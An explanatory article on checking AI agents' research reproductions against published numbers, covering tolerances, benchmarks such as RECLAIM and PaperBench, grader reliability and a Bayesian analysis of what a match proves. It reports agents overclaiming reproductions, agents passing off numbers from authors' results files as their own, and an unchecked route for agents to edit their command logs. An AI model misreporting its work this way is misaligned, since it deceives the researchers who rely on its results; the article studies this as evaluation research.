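# Matching Published Numbers as a Test of Automated Research Reproductions

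## What does it mean to check a reproduction against published numbers?

A reproduction is an attempt to obtain a published study's results again from the study's own data. In machine learning and other mostly computational fields, those results are numbers in tables, such as a classifier's error rate or an algorithm's running time. Researchers commonly judge a reproduction by checking whether its numbers agree with the published ones. AI agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps without a person directing each step, now attempt many reproductions, and researchers judge most of them the same way.

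People who check a reproduction against published numbers infer that if the numbers agree, the new code implements the method correctly. This inference is often right, but different computations can produce the same final number. How much the agreement proves depends on what the second team started from and on what people mean by "agree" and "correctly".

### Rerunning, reimplementing, replicating

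The easiest way to check a published result is to download the authors' code and data and rerun them. If the authors released no code, or if a team wants a more independent check, it can do a reimplementation, which means writing a new program from the paper's description and running it on the original data. A team can also do a replication, which means collecting new data and repeating the whole study, as psychologists do when they recruit new participants. Reruns and reimplementations both count as reproductions because they use the original data.

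Different fields define "reproducibility" and "replicability" differently, sometimes in opposite senses. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data, methods and code, and replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that each collected their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results other people have obtained again, used the two words roughly the other way round until its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped them in version 1.1 of the badges. Under that version, a paper earns "Results Reproduced" when an independent group gets the same result with the authors' own artifacts (their code, data and so on), and "Results Replicated" when the group develops its artifacts completely independently.

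A reimplementation runs new code on the original data, so it fits neither of the National Academies' terms, because reproducibility requires the original code and replication requires new data. The closest badge is "Results Replicated". In practice, people use these terms more loosely. On sysartifacts' *Badges*, a page for computer-systems conferences, "Results Reproduced" requires only that the second team used the authors' artifacts "in part". Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, called their attempt to reproduce 30 highly cited AI papers a replication study, although they used the original data.

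A matching number matters as evidence about the method mainly when a team reimplements the paper. A team that reruns the original code is already using the original method, so a match mostly shows that it installed everything properly. The National Academies expect exactly the same values from such a rerun in many cases, but they warn that exact agreement does not make the computation correct, since an unnoticed bug will produce the same wrong figure again. With a reimplementation, nobody knows in advance whether the new code carries out the method. Reimplementation is also much harder. Gundersen and colleagues, who limited themselves to 40 hours per paper, fully or partly reproduced 86% of the articles that came with code and data, and 33% of those that came with data alone.

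### An example: 79.42% on EuroSAT

*SharpZO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to adapt CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a piece of text. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts, typically "a photo of a" followed by a category name, and choosing the category whose text fits best. SharpZO leaves CLIP unchanged and adjusts 512 numbers that shift the internal representation of the opening part of that text.

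SharpZO is meant for small devices that cannot work backwards through a model to calculate how each number should change, as ordinary training does, so it only runs the model forwards and records the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. In its first stage, it samples 40 candidate settings at a time and moves the search towards the better ones. In its second stage, it nudges the numbers in a random direction and then the opposite one, compares the two losses, and takes a step based on the difference.

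Yang and colleagues tried the method on eleven image collections, including EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures sorted by land use. On EuroSAT they reported an accuracy of 79.42%, which is the share of pictures the model labeled correctly in a test set kept separate from the training pictures. CLIP without tuning reached 47.60%, and ZIP, the nearest rival method in the same table, reached 74.19%.

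*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine learning papers. Its entry for SharpZO specifies the version of CLIP, the amount of training data (16 labelled pictures per category) and the target number, an accuracy of 79.42%. An agent succeeds if it obtains that accuracy, within a tolerance, from an experiment it ran itself. The tolerance is the largest difference from the target number that still counts as a match. People who check papers by hand use a tolerance too. According to sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, reviewers try to reproduce results "within the allowed tolerance".

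A tolerance is necessary because SharpZO randomly draws its starting values, and later its candidates and nudges. These draws are determined by a seed, the number that initializes the computer's random-number generator. Running the same method with a different seed gives different draws and usually a slightly different accuracy. The results table in Yang and colleagues has one figure per dataset and no error bars, so readers can't tell from it how much accuracy would vary between runs of the original code.

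Hyperparameters, the settings a person fixes before training, also affect the number. They are separate from the 512 numbers that training finds. One hyperparameter of SharpZO, a scaling factor, controls how strongly the first stage allows for bad outcomes close to the current setting. Yang and colleagues got their 79.42% with the factor at 0.1, 76.32% with 0.5, and 79.22% with 0.05. Somebody who typed 0.05 by mistake would get a result only 0.2 percentage points below the target, so comparing the numbers would hardly reveal the mistake.

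They also tried a larger change, replacing the pruning rule that SharpZO's second stage uses to ignore some of the 512 numbers. This rule is one of the paper's contributions. With the ordinary rule in its place, accuracy was between 76.12% and 78.07%, depending on how much they pruned. Under a tolerance of two points, the best of these results would count as a match even though a central part of the method was missing.

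The row for ZIP shows how closely a target number is tied to its settings. The original ZIP paper reported 64.60% on EuroSAT with a limit of 5,000 queries to the model. Yang and colleagues reran ZIP without that limit and got the 74.19% figure. A team reproducing ZIP on EuroSAT could aim for either number, but would need to know whether the query limit applied.

### Faithful to the paper or to the code

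An implementation is faithful when it carries out the same method as the original. However, the method described in the paper can differ from the one implemented in the program that produced the numbers, and then no reimplementation can be faithful to both. Salunkhe and colleagues found seven papers whose released configuration or model card did not match the text.

More often the text leaves something open. As Gundersen and colleagues point out, an article cannot cover every design decision, so anyone who works from it has to make assumptions. SharpZO has such gaps even though it is fairly well documented, with a full table of hyperparameters. Yang and colleagues write that the 512 numbers start from a Gaussian distribution N(0, 0.02). In mathematical notation the second figure is usually the variance, which would make the standard deviation about 0.14. But programmers often write the standard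 deviation there instead, which would make it 0.02, about seven times smaller. Anyone who doesn't check the released code has to guess which is meant.

The formula for the second stage raises a harder problem. SharpZO masks out half of the 512 numbers so that its random nudges fall on the ones that matter most. The printed formula applies the mask to the nudge when the program measures the loss, but uses the unmasked nudge in the step that follows. Read literally, the masked numbers change at every step even though the measurement gives no information about which way they should move. The original code may do exactly this, or the formula may contain a mistake. A programmer who follows the formula will match the text but perhaps not the code, and applying the mask to the step as well may match the code or neither.

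The two standards differ on the target number. The authors' program produced the 79.42%, however the paper describes that program. Comparing a new result with the target therefore mainly tests whether the new code behaves like the old code, but the person or agent reimplementing the method has only the description to work from. Readers usually want to know whether the method described in the paper gives the result.

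### Three grades of agreement

How close is close enough? Builders of computer simulations took up the question long before there were AI agents. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, modified Sugarscape, a large simulation of an artificial society, until it could reproduce the results of a much smaller model of how culture spreads. From that exercise they drew three grades of agreement, here with examples from SharpZO:

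- Numerical identity means exactly the same figures. Example: a rerun of the authors' code with the same seed gives 79.42% again.
- Distributional equivalence means that two programs, each run many times, give spreads of results that a statistical test cannot tell apart. Example: forty runs of the authors' code and forty runs of a new program scatter around the same accuracy in the same way.
- Relational equivalence means the same pattern among the results, even if the values differ. Example: SharpZO beats ZIP on EuroSAT, and ZIP beats untuned CLIP.

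Axtell and colleagues did not expect numerical identity from any model with randomness in it. They regarded relational equivalence as weaker than distributional equivalence, but enough for many theoretical purposes. Some reviewers also look for relational equivalence. At SIGMOD, a database conference, reviewers check, for example, that one algorithm is still significantly faster than another. They do not expect identical running times unless they have identical hardware. Gundersen and colleagues accepted either an identical outcome or a different one that led to the same conclusion under the same analysis.

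A match with a target number fits none of the three grades well. It resembles distributional equivalence, but with a single run on each side and a tolerance in place of the spread, which nobody has measured. To test for distributional equivalence, Axtell and colleagues needed the 210 individual data points behind the original results, which Axelrod, a co-author who had written the smaller model, could supply. The SharpZO results table has only one value for EuroSAT. A match does not establish the relational grade either, since an agent can reach 79.42% without running ZIP.

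Even the proper statistical comparison can overlook a real difference between programs, as the team's own case shows. Axelrod's model consists of a grid of villages, each with a handful of cultural traits. Villages copy traits from their neighbours, more readily when they are already alike, until no further change is possible. The result is the number of distinct cultural regions that remain. The team knew of one remaining difference between the programs and judged it too small to remove. Axelrod's program picked the next village at random every time, so one village could act twice before another had acted at all. Sugarscape worked through a shuffled list, so every village acted once per round.

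Eleven of twelve comparisons showed no statistically detectable difference. In the twelfth, on the largest grid tested, Axelrod's program left 16.25 regions on average and Sugarscape left 9.23. When Axtell and colleagues changed the order of activation to Axelrod's, that discrepancy disappeared. If they had run only the smaller grids, they would have had no sign that the order mattered. Checking the relational pattern would not have revealed the problem either, because Sugarscape still produced fewer regions on the largest grid than on the middle one, which was the surprising result Axelrod cared about.

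They also noticed that the test makes it easier to declare two programs equivalent when a team makes fewer runs, because differences are then harder to detect. They thought a better test would start by assuming that the programs differ by more than some stated percentage, and require the data to rule that out.

### Why the number often replaces the reading

Axtell and colleagues checked more than the numbers. Epstein and Axtell, who had built Sugarscape, travelled to Michigan to clear up ambiguities in Axelrod's text. Two months later, while preparing to write up the results, Axtell realised that the programs still differed in another way. When one village copied from another, Axelrod's rule changed the village whose turn it was, while Sugarscape's changed its neighbour. This made a subtle difference at the edges of the grid, where villages have fewer neighbours. Axtell corrected the rule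 and regenerated the data. The exercise took Axelrod about 23 hours and Axtell about 37, for a target model of some 1,500 lines.

Few reproductions by agents are checked that closely. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one drive around the 2026 ICML machine learning conference that involved 2,200 papers, according to its organiser. Checking each paper as closely as Axtell and Axelrod checked one model, at 60 hours per paper, would take one person more than sixty years of full-time work. An agent's run in RECLAIM cost about 12 dollars on average, and its record can include hundreds of steps, with logs and saved files. Because there is so much to check, Salunkhe and colleagues gave the main grading to another language model, which can go through a run in minutes.

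Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their researchers are leaving more and more of the work of running experiments to agents, while still deciding for themselves which results to trust. A researcher can check a reproduction by reading the agent's code against the paper, which takes hours, or by comparing the reproduced number with the published one, which takes seconds. With many runs to check, researchers often have to rely on comparing the numbers instead of reading the code.

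## How do automated systems decide that a result has been reproduced?

Comparing two numbers takes seconds once somebody has chosen the numbers, decided how close they must be, and made sure the agent did not copy the answer from the paper. A person checking one reproduction by hand can settle these questions along the way, but people who build benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI agents, have to write rules for them in advance. These rules differ considerably between benchmarks.

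### Choosing what to compare

The easiest reproductions to grade are reruns of existing code. In CORE-Bench, a benchmark that Siegel and colleagues released in 2024, agents run the code that came with a paper and report the results. Siegel and colleagues included only papers with working code, ran that code repeatedly, and calculated an interval from the results. An agent's answer is correct if it falls inside the interval. Salunkhe and colleagues describe CORE-Bench as effectively saturated in 2026, meaning that recent models score so close to the maximum that their scores barely distinguish them. In AutoExperiment, a related benchmark, Kim and colleagues made the task harder by removing up to five functions from the working code of four papers.

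An agent that reimplements a paper from scratch can do a lot of correct work without reaching a final result. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) designed *PaperBench* to give partial credit for that work. They gave agents 20 papers from ICML 2024, with clarifications from the papers' authors, and asked them to write all the code themselves. They worked with one author of each paper to write a rubric, which the agents never saw.

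The rubric is a tree of requirements, and the top one is that the agent reproduced the paper's core contributions. Each requirement branches into smaller ones, down to items that an expert could check in less than 15 minutes. A grader marks each smallest item as pass or fail, and each larger requirement gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If a requirement has two items with weights of 3 and 1, and the agent passes only the first, the requirement scores 75%. The score at the top of the tree is the agent's score for the paper.

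There are three types of item:

- For a code-development item, the grader reads the source code and decides whether it implements some part of the method correctly.
- For an execution item, the grader decides whether a particular experiment ran.
- For a result-match item, the grader decides whether the outcome agrees with a particular result in the paper.

Of the 8,316 items in the 20 rubrics, only 566 (7%) concern matching results, while 4,076 (49%) concern execution and 3,674 (44%) concern code development. The share of result-match items ranges from 41% for a paper on image generation to less than 2% for one on reinforcement learning. Shares of the score may differ from these shares of the item count, because Starace and colleagues weighted every requirement by hand according to its importance.

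An agent can therefore do fairly well on PaperBench without reproducing any results. In one setup of the original tests, in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% overall but 0.0% on the result-match items. Agents are much stronger now, but people showed a similar pattern. Starace and colleagues recruited machine learning researchers who had a PhD or were working on one, and took the best of three attempts on each of three papers. After 48 hours of work, these attempts scored 41.4% overall, with 72.4% on code items, 20.4% on execution items and 8.9% on result-match items.

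Salunkhe and colleagues took the opposite approach in RECLAIM, their September 2026 benchmark, and chose a single result from each of 100 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. Before any agent started, they fixed a "match target" for each paper, which consists of a metric, its published value, the data it applies to, the experimental settings, and the standard a run must meet. They looked for the cheapest experiment that would still support the paper's central claim, since headline results often come from the largest and most expensive models.

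They sorted the papers into three tiers according to what the authors had released:

- Run: the authors released code, data and trained weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so the agent only has to run or evaluate them. There are 34 of these papers.
- Retrain: the authors released no trained weights, so the agent has to train the model first. There are 33 papers in this tier.
- Reimplement: the authors released no code, so the agent has to write the method from the paper's description. There are 33 of these too.

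Only the last tier consists entirely of reimplementations, and it is larger than it would be in a random sample. Salunkhe and colleagues could verify what the authors had released for 687 NeurIPS papers, and 13% of those papers belonged in this tier.

### How close is close enough?

The interval in CORE-Bench is narrow if the authors' code gives almost the same result every time and wide if the results vary. Calculating it requires working code from the authors, which a team reimplementing a paper usually lacks. The interval also comes from new runs of that code, so it measures agreement with the authors' program, even if the paper reports different numbers.

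PaperBench sets no general tolerance for numerical differences. Each result-match item describes an outcome in words, and the grader decides whether the agent's results agree with it. Some outcomes are patterns, such as an item requiring that removing a certain term from a forecasting method lowers its average score in every setup. This is the relational grade of agreement that Axtell and colleagues described.

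RECLAIM's standard for reproduction depends on the claim. For 62 of the 100 papers, the agent's result must match a published value within the tolerance stated by the paper's authors, or within 5% if they state none. For another 21 papers, the agent must beat a baseline, an existing method that the new one competes with. Any margin is enough, so 41% against 40% counts. For 14 papers, the result must clear a threshold. The remaining three involve the size of a difference or a range, and one has no recorded standard.

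The 5% tolerance is relative to the published value, which makes it generous for accuracies and similar scores. The target for SharpZO, the image-classification method from the previous section, is 79.42%, so anything from about 75.4% to 83.4% counts as a match. That range includes every result Yang and colleagues got when they replaced their own pruning rule with the ordinary one, and the rival method ZIP falls outside it by little more than a percentage point.

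The tolerance also doesn't depend on how much a result varies between runs. One of the RECLAIM papers proposes TAMI, a method for predicting links in networks that change over time, and reports an average precision of 98.89%. An agent trained TAMI with five seeds and got results between 98.88% and 98.92%. The 5% rule would have accepted anything down to about 93.9%, a margin more than a hundred times as wide as the range of the five runs.

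Sometimes the tolerance is wider than the improvement a paper reports. LayerNorm Scaling changes how language models normalise their internal signals. The paper reports a perplexity of 25.76 with the change and 26.73 without it, where lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. The target in RECLAIM is 25.76 and the tolerance runs from about 24.5 to 27.0, so the published result without the method would count as a match for the result with it.

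An agent reproducing this paper got 24.93 with the method and 25.07 without it. Both numbers are within the tolerance, but the improvement shrank from 0.97 to 0.14. The auditor, a language model that grades the runs, scored this one as reproduced. It noted the smaller gap and attributed it to the agent's use of a single seed.

The agent had worked carefully. It found that the released training script never switched the method on, because one part of the code converted the method's name to lower case and another part checked for it in capitals. Before training, it fixed the error and confirmed that the model's outputs changed. If it had missed the bug, it would have trained the ordinary model, and its result would probably still have matched the published number.

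### Making sure the number is real

A matching number doesn't show that a result was reproduced if the agent copied it from the paper. Starace and colleagues therefore require each agent to submit a script that produces all its results, then run the script on a fresh machine and grade the output. They also forbid agents to use the original authors' code or other people's reproductions of the same paper. A simple program searches the agents' logs for banned web addresses, and people review what it finds. They disqualified 10 of 646 runs this way.

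The grader in PaperBench is also a language model. It reads the source code but not the output for code-development items, and the output but not the source code for result-match items. An agent with a wrong implementation and the right number would therefore pass the result-match item and could lose points only on the code-development items.

RECLAIM's auditor goes through the records of each run instead of running the code again. Its instructions tell it to trust nothing the agent reports and to start from a score of zero. It works through six criteria:

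1. It restates the target and the standard the result must meet.
2. It looks for evidence that the agent ran code that computed the metric, such as logs, running times and output files.
3. It finds the agent's measured value in those files.
4. It tries to show that the value is not genuine. The agent might have typed the number into the code, copied it from the paper, scored its predictions against its own answers, or used an easier dataset.
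5. It compares the value with the target. A match counts only if the checks in steps 2 to 4 found no problem.
6. It notes whether the agent carried out the experiment behind the claim, and whether it fixed its seeds or averaged over several runs.

The auditor gives a score from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as reproduced. If it finds a serious violation in step 4, such as a number copied from the paper, the scoring program sets the score to zero regardless of the score the auditor proposed.

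Many repositories contain files of finished results that the authors released, and an agent can copy the answer from one of them. Salunkhe and colleagues let agents use released weights and data but require them to compute the graded number themselves, because a results file would contain the same number even if the paper were wrong. An agent that admits it took the number from such a file can get at most 4 points, and one that presents the number as its own measurement gets zero.

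The sixth item, methodological fidelity, has no points of its own. Its notes on seeds and repeated runs don't affect the tolerance. They can separate a 10 from a 9, but both scores count as reproduced. A departure from the published protocol can still prevent a result from counting as reproduced, because the score levels have conditions. A 10 requires the right experiment, protocol, data and scale. A result within the tolerance gets only a 7, a partial reproduction, if the agent departed from the protocol in a way that the auditor can't dismiss as harmless. Using the wrong dataset can reduce the score to zero.

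So fidelity affects the score, but mostly fidelity to the experiment. The auditor has to check that the agent used the right benchmark and measured the right quantity, but the rubric has no step for comparing the new code with the paper's method equation by equation. It does limit an "unvalidated reimplementation", one the agent trusted without checking it against any reference, to 4 points. However, the usual way to validate a reimplementation is to check whether one of its parts reproduces another number from the paper, such as the baseline's accuracy, which is also number matching.

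The audit also has a practical weakness. The agent can write to the folder that holds the log of its commands, and Salunkhe and colleagues have no check that would detect edits to the log. They tell the auditor to treat the whole folder as unverified and to trace each number to the command that produced it, but the list of commands is in the same folder.

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), a newer benchmark, combines a rubric with a similar penalty for fake evidence. A language model rates an agent's experimental work on four dimensions: whether the agent implemented the method, whether it ran the experiments, whether its evidence supports each claim it had to test, and how far it got towards settling each claim. The plain average of the four ratings makes up half of the overall score. An item gets zero if it depends on leaked reference material or on experiments that never took place.

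The systems also differ in whether they show the agent the published numbers. RECLAIM gives its agents the number they have to reach, but they have to work out the settings from the paper. In ReplicationBench, an astrophysics benchmark, the builders mask the numbers before the agent starts.

| System | What the grader compares | Tolerance | What the agent sees | What else the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
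| CORE-Bench | The agent's answers and repeated runs of the authors' code | An interval calculated from those runs | The authors' code | The method needs no check, as the code is the authors' own |
| PaperBench, Starace and colleagues | Hundreds of small requirements per paper on average, about 7% of them on results | The grader decides for each item | The paper and its results, but not the rubric | Whether the code looks correct and runs on a fresh machine; use of banned websites |
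| RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues | One result per paper | For a published value, the authors' tolerance, or 5% if they state none; for a baseline, any improvement | The target number, but not the settings behind it | Whether the agent's own run produced the number; data, protocol and scale |
| *ResearchFlow-Eval* | The evidence for each required claim | A written criterion for each item, which the grader rates | The reference material is off limits | Whether the agent implemented the method and ran the experiments; leaks and fabrication |

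### Can a language model apply the rules?

A language model applies most of these rules. To test their model grader, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the model's decisions with their own. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is high only if most of the items the model passes deserve to pass and the model passes most of the items that deserve it. A perfect grader scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.49 on this test. The model they chose, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.83.

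The judge model scored 0.94 on result-match items, 0.82 on execution items, and 0.72 on code-development items. The other models tested were also best at judging results and, except for the smallest, worst at judging code. Most of the models were therefore least reliable at judging whether the code does what the paper describes, which is what a reader of a reimplementation would most like to know. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

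Salunkhe and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on a larger scale. Three people graded all 396 runs that started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's F1 against the human graders was 0.82 on whether a run had reproduced its target. The auditor accepted 73 runs. If the graders had also accepted 73, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that about 60 runs were on both lists.

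That is decent agreement, but the graders used the same rubric and records as the auditor. The figure measures how well a model applies RECLAIM's rules, not whether the runs that pass are faithful implementations. Both the graders and the auditor would accept a subtly wrong program if the records looked clean and the number matched. Because only one person graded each run, nobody knows how often two people would have disagreed.

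### What happened in 400 runs

Salunkhe and colleagues gave all 100 papers to four agents, built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the results don't show what the strongest agents of late 2026 can do. In the Run tier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best, reproducing 41% of the papers. In the Retrain tier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 tied for best at 27%. In the Reimplement tier, Muse Spark 1.2 did best at 15%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 12%.

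The agents' own verdicts were unreliable in both directions. Together, the four agents claimed 128 reproductions, of which the auditor's count was 73. MiniMax-M2.7 overclaimed the most, with 43 claims against 10 confirmed reproductions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the auditor confirmed 27. The organisers of the 2026 ICML reproduction drive also told their grading model not to trust the agents' assessments, and they rechecked every claim to have refuted a result.

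Few of the 73 confirmed reproductions provide much evidence about whether agents can turn a description into correct code. The agent ran the authors' own main program in 58 of them, and only 13 came from the Reimplement tier.

A language model also read the records and labelled most runs by their main outcome. It labelled 76 runs as having used the right pipeline but missed the tolerance, slightly more than the number of confirmed reproductions. The Reimplement tier had 15 such runs and 13 that matched. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of these misses come from mistakes by the agent and how many from random variation or different hardware, because nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same machines. Some of the original numbers could also be wrong.

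The most common mistake was to write part or all of the method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. This happened in 63 runs, 38 of them in the Reimplement tier. In one of these runs, the paper reported 61.4% accuracy for a baseline and 65.9% for the new method. The agent's baseline reached only 54.21%, so there was already a problem before it added the new method. The agent built the full method anyway, and its best result was 40.82%. Successful agents that had to rebuild something usually checked it against a published number before spending much computing time on it.

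In nine runs, the agent's own experiment missed the target, and the agent reported a better number from the authors' files. A grader who compared only the reported values with the paper's could have accepted these numbers as matches.

### The case for matching numbers

A number needs a lot of checking before anyone can trust it, but benchmark developers have several reasons for not grading the method directly.

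Comparing numbers leaves less room for opinion than other methods, whose results can depend heavily on who is grading. Salunkhe and colleagues point to AI-Researcher, a system that carries out research and writes papers about it. Its builders asked several language models whether its papers were comparable to the human originals. The share judged comparable ranged from 13.64% to 81.82%, depending on the model. In another project, language models gave a system's papers 6.1 out of 10 on average, and human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8. With a fixed target and tolerance, two graders who agree on what the agent measured must also agree on whether it matched.

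Matching numbers also takes less time and money than grading with a rubric. The rubrics for PaperBench took several weeks per paper and needed an author's help. Grading an attempt by hand took tens of hours, and even with o3-mini it cost about 66 dollars. For RECLAIM, a language model proposed the targets and people checked them, and Salunkhe and colleagues expect to be able to build a new set from each year's conferences. The saving is smaller than it looks, though, because only the comparison is easy. A person or a model still has to go through the run's records to find out where the number came from.

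RECLAIM scores are also easier to compare across papers than PaperBench scores. A RECLAIM score of 41% means that an agent reproduced 41 out of every 100 targets. In PaperBench, the same score on two papers can represent very different achievements, because each rubric has its own items and weights. RECLAIM isn't completely uniform either, because an agent can pass one paper by barely beating a baseline but has to come within 5% of a value on another.

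Finally, matching a number allows for different ways of reaching it. A programmer might organise the code differently from the authors, use another library, or find a faster way to do the same calculation. A grader with a detailed checklist could mark some of these choices as errors. Under RECLAIM's rules, an agent may take "any faithful route" to the result, and a new strategy scores as well as the authors' own. However, an unfaithful route can lead to the same number, and the grader then has to read the code to notice.

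When Starace and colleagues designed PaperBench, they considered a rubric made up only of result-match items, because matching a paper's results replicates it "by definition". They decided against it because agents would get no credit for partial progress. They also considered using only code items, because correct code would produce the expected results when run. They rejected that option because in practice nobody can fully establish that code is correct without running it.

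## How much does a match raise the probability that an implementation is faithful?

If an agent writes a program from a paper's description and the program's result falls within the tolerance, a reader has more reason to think that the program is faithful. That reason is stronger the less often an unfaithful program would also have matched.

### The likelihood ratio

Write F for a faithful implementation, U for an unfaithful one and M for a match. P(M | F) is the probability of a match if the implementation is faithful. The reader wants to know P(F | M), the probability that the implementation is faithful if it matches. Bayes' rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, connects the two:

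P(F | M) = P(F) × P(M | F) ÷ P(M)

P(U | M) = P(U) × P(M | U) ÷ P(M)

Dividing the top line by the bottom one cancels P(M):

P(F | M) ÷ P(U | M) = [P(F) ÷ P(U)] × [P(M | F) ÷ P(M | U)]

The left side is the posterior odds, or the odds of faithfulness after the match. The right side is the prior odds (the odds before anyone ran the program) multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose half of 200 implementations are faithful, so the prior odds are even. Suppose also that 80% of the faithful ones match, and the rest miss for reasons such as random variation between runs. If 60% of the unfaithful ones match too, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33. Then 80 of the 140 matching implementations are faithful, so a match raises the probability only from 50% to 57%. If just 5% of the unfaithful ones match, the likelihood ratio is 16, and the probability rises to 80 in 85, or 94%.

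The faithful programs matched equally often in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the unfaithful ones. Even if every faithful program matched, a match would raise the probability only to 62.5% with a false match rate of 60%. In the 60% case, a miss is more informative than a match. Twenty faithful and 40 unfaithful programs miss, so a miss lowers the probability from 50% to 33%.

A prior of 50% may be too high for agents. In RECLAIM's Reimplement tier, 28 of 132 runs either reproduced the target or ran the right pipeline and missed the tolerance. Counting all 28 as faithful would put the prior at about 20%. A likelihood ratio of 1.33 would raise that to 25%, and a ratio of 16 would raise it to 80%.

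### Which wrong versions of SharpZO would match?

SharpZO, whose target is 79.42% on EuroSAT, is in RECLAIM's Run tier, where agents can use the authors' code. Suppose instead that an agent has to write the method itself and a grader applies the same tolerance.

Because the SharpZO paper states no tolerance, Salunkhe and colleagues apply their default of 5%. This allows a difference of 3.97 points either way, for a range of 75.45% to 83.39%. The range is two-sided, so an agent that reached 84% would miss, even though its classifier would be better than the published one. Targets that require the agent to beat a baseline or clear a threshold are one-sided. The auditor can note that a tighter tolerance would suit a claim better, but it has to grade with the default.

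Yang and colleagues published enough comparisons to show which incorrect implementations would match their results. They don't name a dataset in their two tables of altered settings, but the best value in each is 79.42%, the EuroSAT result.

| What produces the result | Accuracy | Within 5% of the target? | Within one point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 47.60% | No | No |
| BBT, a rival method | 70.48% | No | No |
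| CraFT, a rival method | 72.07% | No | No |
| BlackVIP, a rival method | 73.10% | No | No |
| ZIP, a rival method, as rerun for the SharpZO paper | 74.19% | No | No |
| SharpZO with the ordinary pruning rule (5 results) | 76.12% to 78.07% | Yes | No |
| SharpZO with a scaling factor of 0.5 | 76.32% | Yes | No |
| SharpZO with a scaling factor of 0.001 | 77.74% | Yes | No |
| SharpZO with a scaling factor of 0.01 or 0.05 (2 results) | 79.03% and 79.22% | Yes | Yes |
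| SharpZO pruning the wrong share of the numbers (4 results) | 78.91% to 79.21% | Yes | Yes |
| SharpZO with ResNet-50, a different image network | 80.77% | Yes | No |

The altered versions of SharpZO all fall inside the matching range, while the rival methods all fall outside it. Even a scaling factor of 0.001, which almost switches off SharpZO's "sharpness-aware" allowance for bad outcomes nearby, gives a result well inside the range. RECLAIM's auditor would probably notice the wrong image network when it checked the experiment, but it could not detect the error from the accuracy.

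An agent might also tune the prompt by backpropagation, the usual training method, which SharpZO is meant to avoid. CoOp, an older method, does this. *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports 83.3% for CoOp on EuroSAT, just inside the range, using a version of CLIP that divides pictures into larger patches. The same paper reports 82.7% for TaskRes, another competing method, and 92.1% for its own method, CLIP-LoRA, which would be too accurate to match.

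CLIP-LoRA can also match when trained on less data. *Complementary Subspace Low-Rank Adaptation of Vision-Language Models for Few-Shot Classification* (2025) lists it at 82.7% with two training pictures per category, where SharpZO used 16. The new method in that paper scores 79.93% with one picture per category, which is half a point from SharpZO's number with a sixteenth of the data.

In the table, 14 of the 19 wrong results (74%) match. If unfaithful programs matched that often and faithful ones matched 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 1.09, and a match would raise the probability that a program is faithful from 50% to 52%. The 74% is not a sound estimate for agents, because Yang and colleagues chose these variants to show how much each setting matters, and agents make different mistakes in different proportions.

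### Narrower tolerances and better targets

A tolerance of one percentage point would exclude eight of the 14 false matches, including every version with the ordinary pruning rule. Six of the 19 wrong results would still match. If faithful programs still matched 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio would rise to 2.5 and the probability to 72%. They might match less often, since a narrow tolerance also excludes faithful runs with unlucky random draws. If their match rate fell to 40%, the probability would be 56%, still slightly higher than with the wide tolerance. The six remaining false matches all come from a wrong setting in an otherwise correct method, which many readers would mind less than a missing component.

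The choice of target matters as much as the tolerance. Yang and colleagues report results on eleven datasets, and on some of them a match would be almost no evidence that the implementation is faithful. The table applies the 5% tolerance to five of the datasets.

| Dataset | SharpZO | Range within 5% | CLIP without tuning | Which of BBT, BlackVIP and ZIP match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 95.09% | 90.3% to 99.8% | 92.94%, a match | All three |
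| Food101 (dishes) | 87.13% | 82.8% to 91.5% | 86.06%, a match | All three |
| ImageNet (objects and animals) | 71.60% | 68.0% to 75.2% | 66.73%, a miss | BBT and ZIP |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 79.42% | 75.4% to 83.4% | 47.60%, a miss | None |
| DTD (textures) | 63.95% | 60.8% to 67.1% | 44.39%, a miss | None |

On Food101, an agent that did no training would match the published number. CLIP already recognises dishes well, so a good method can score only slightly higher than a bad one.

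BBT uses the same kind of evolutionary search as SharpZO's first stage, but it doesn't allow for bad outcomes nearby and has no second stage. Its scores therefore show roughly what an agent would get if it left out both. That agent would match the published score on ImageNet but miss it on EuroSAT by about five points. EuroSAT is one of five datasets on which untuned CLIP and all three rivals miss, so it was a good target, even with a wide tolerance.

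### Why ten matches can be worth little more than one

A paper usually reports many numbers, and matching ten of them seems much more convincing than matching one. If the matches were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply. Ten matches with a ratio of 1.33 each would give a combined ratio of 17.8, slightly higher than the ratio of 16 for the single strong match.

But the same program produces all ten numbers, so an error too small to spoil one of them may be too small to spoil the others. The ratio for a second number must therefore count only programs that already matched the first. If 95% of the faithful programs that matched the first number also match the second, and 90% of the unfaithful ones do too, the second match contributes a ratio of only 1.06. Together the two matches raise the probability from 50% to 58%, whereas two independent matches would have raised it to 64%.

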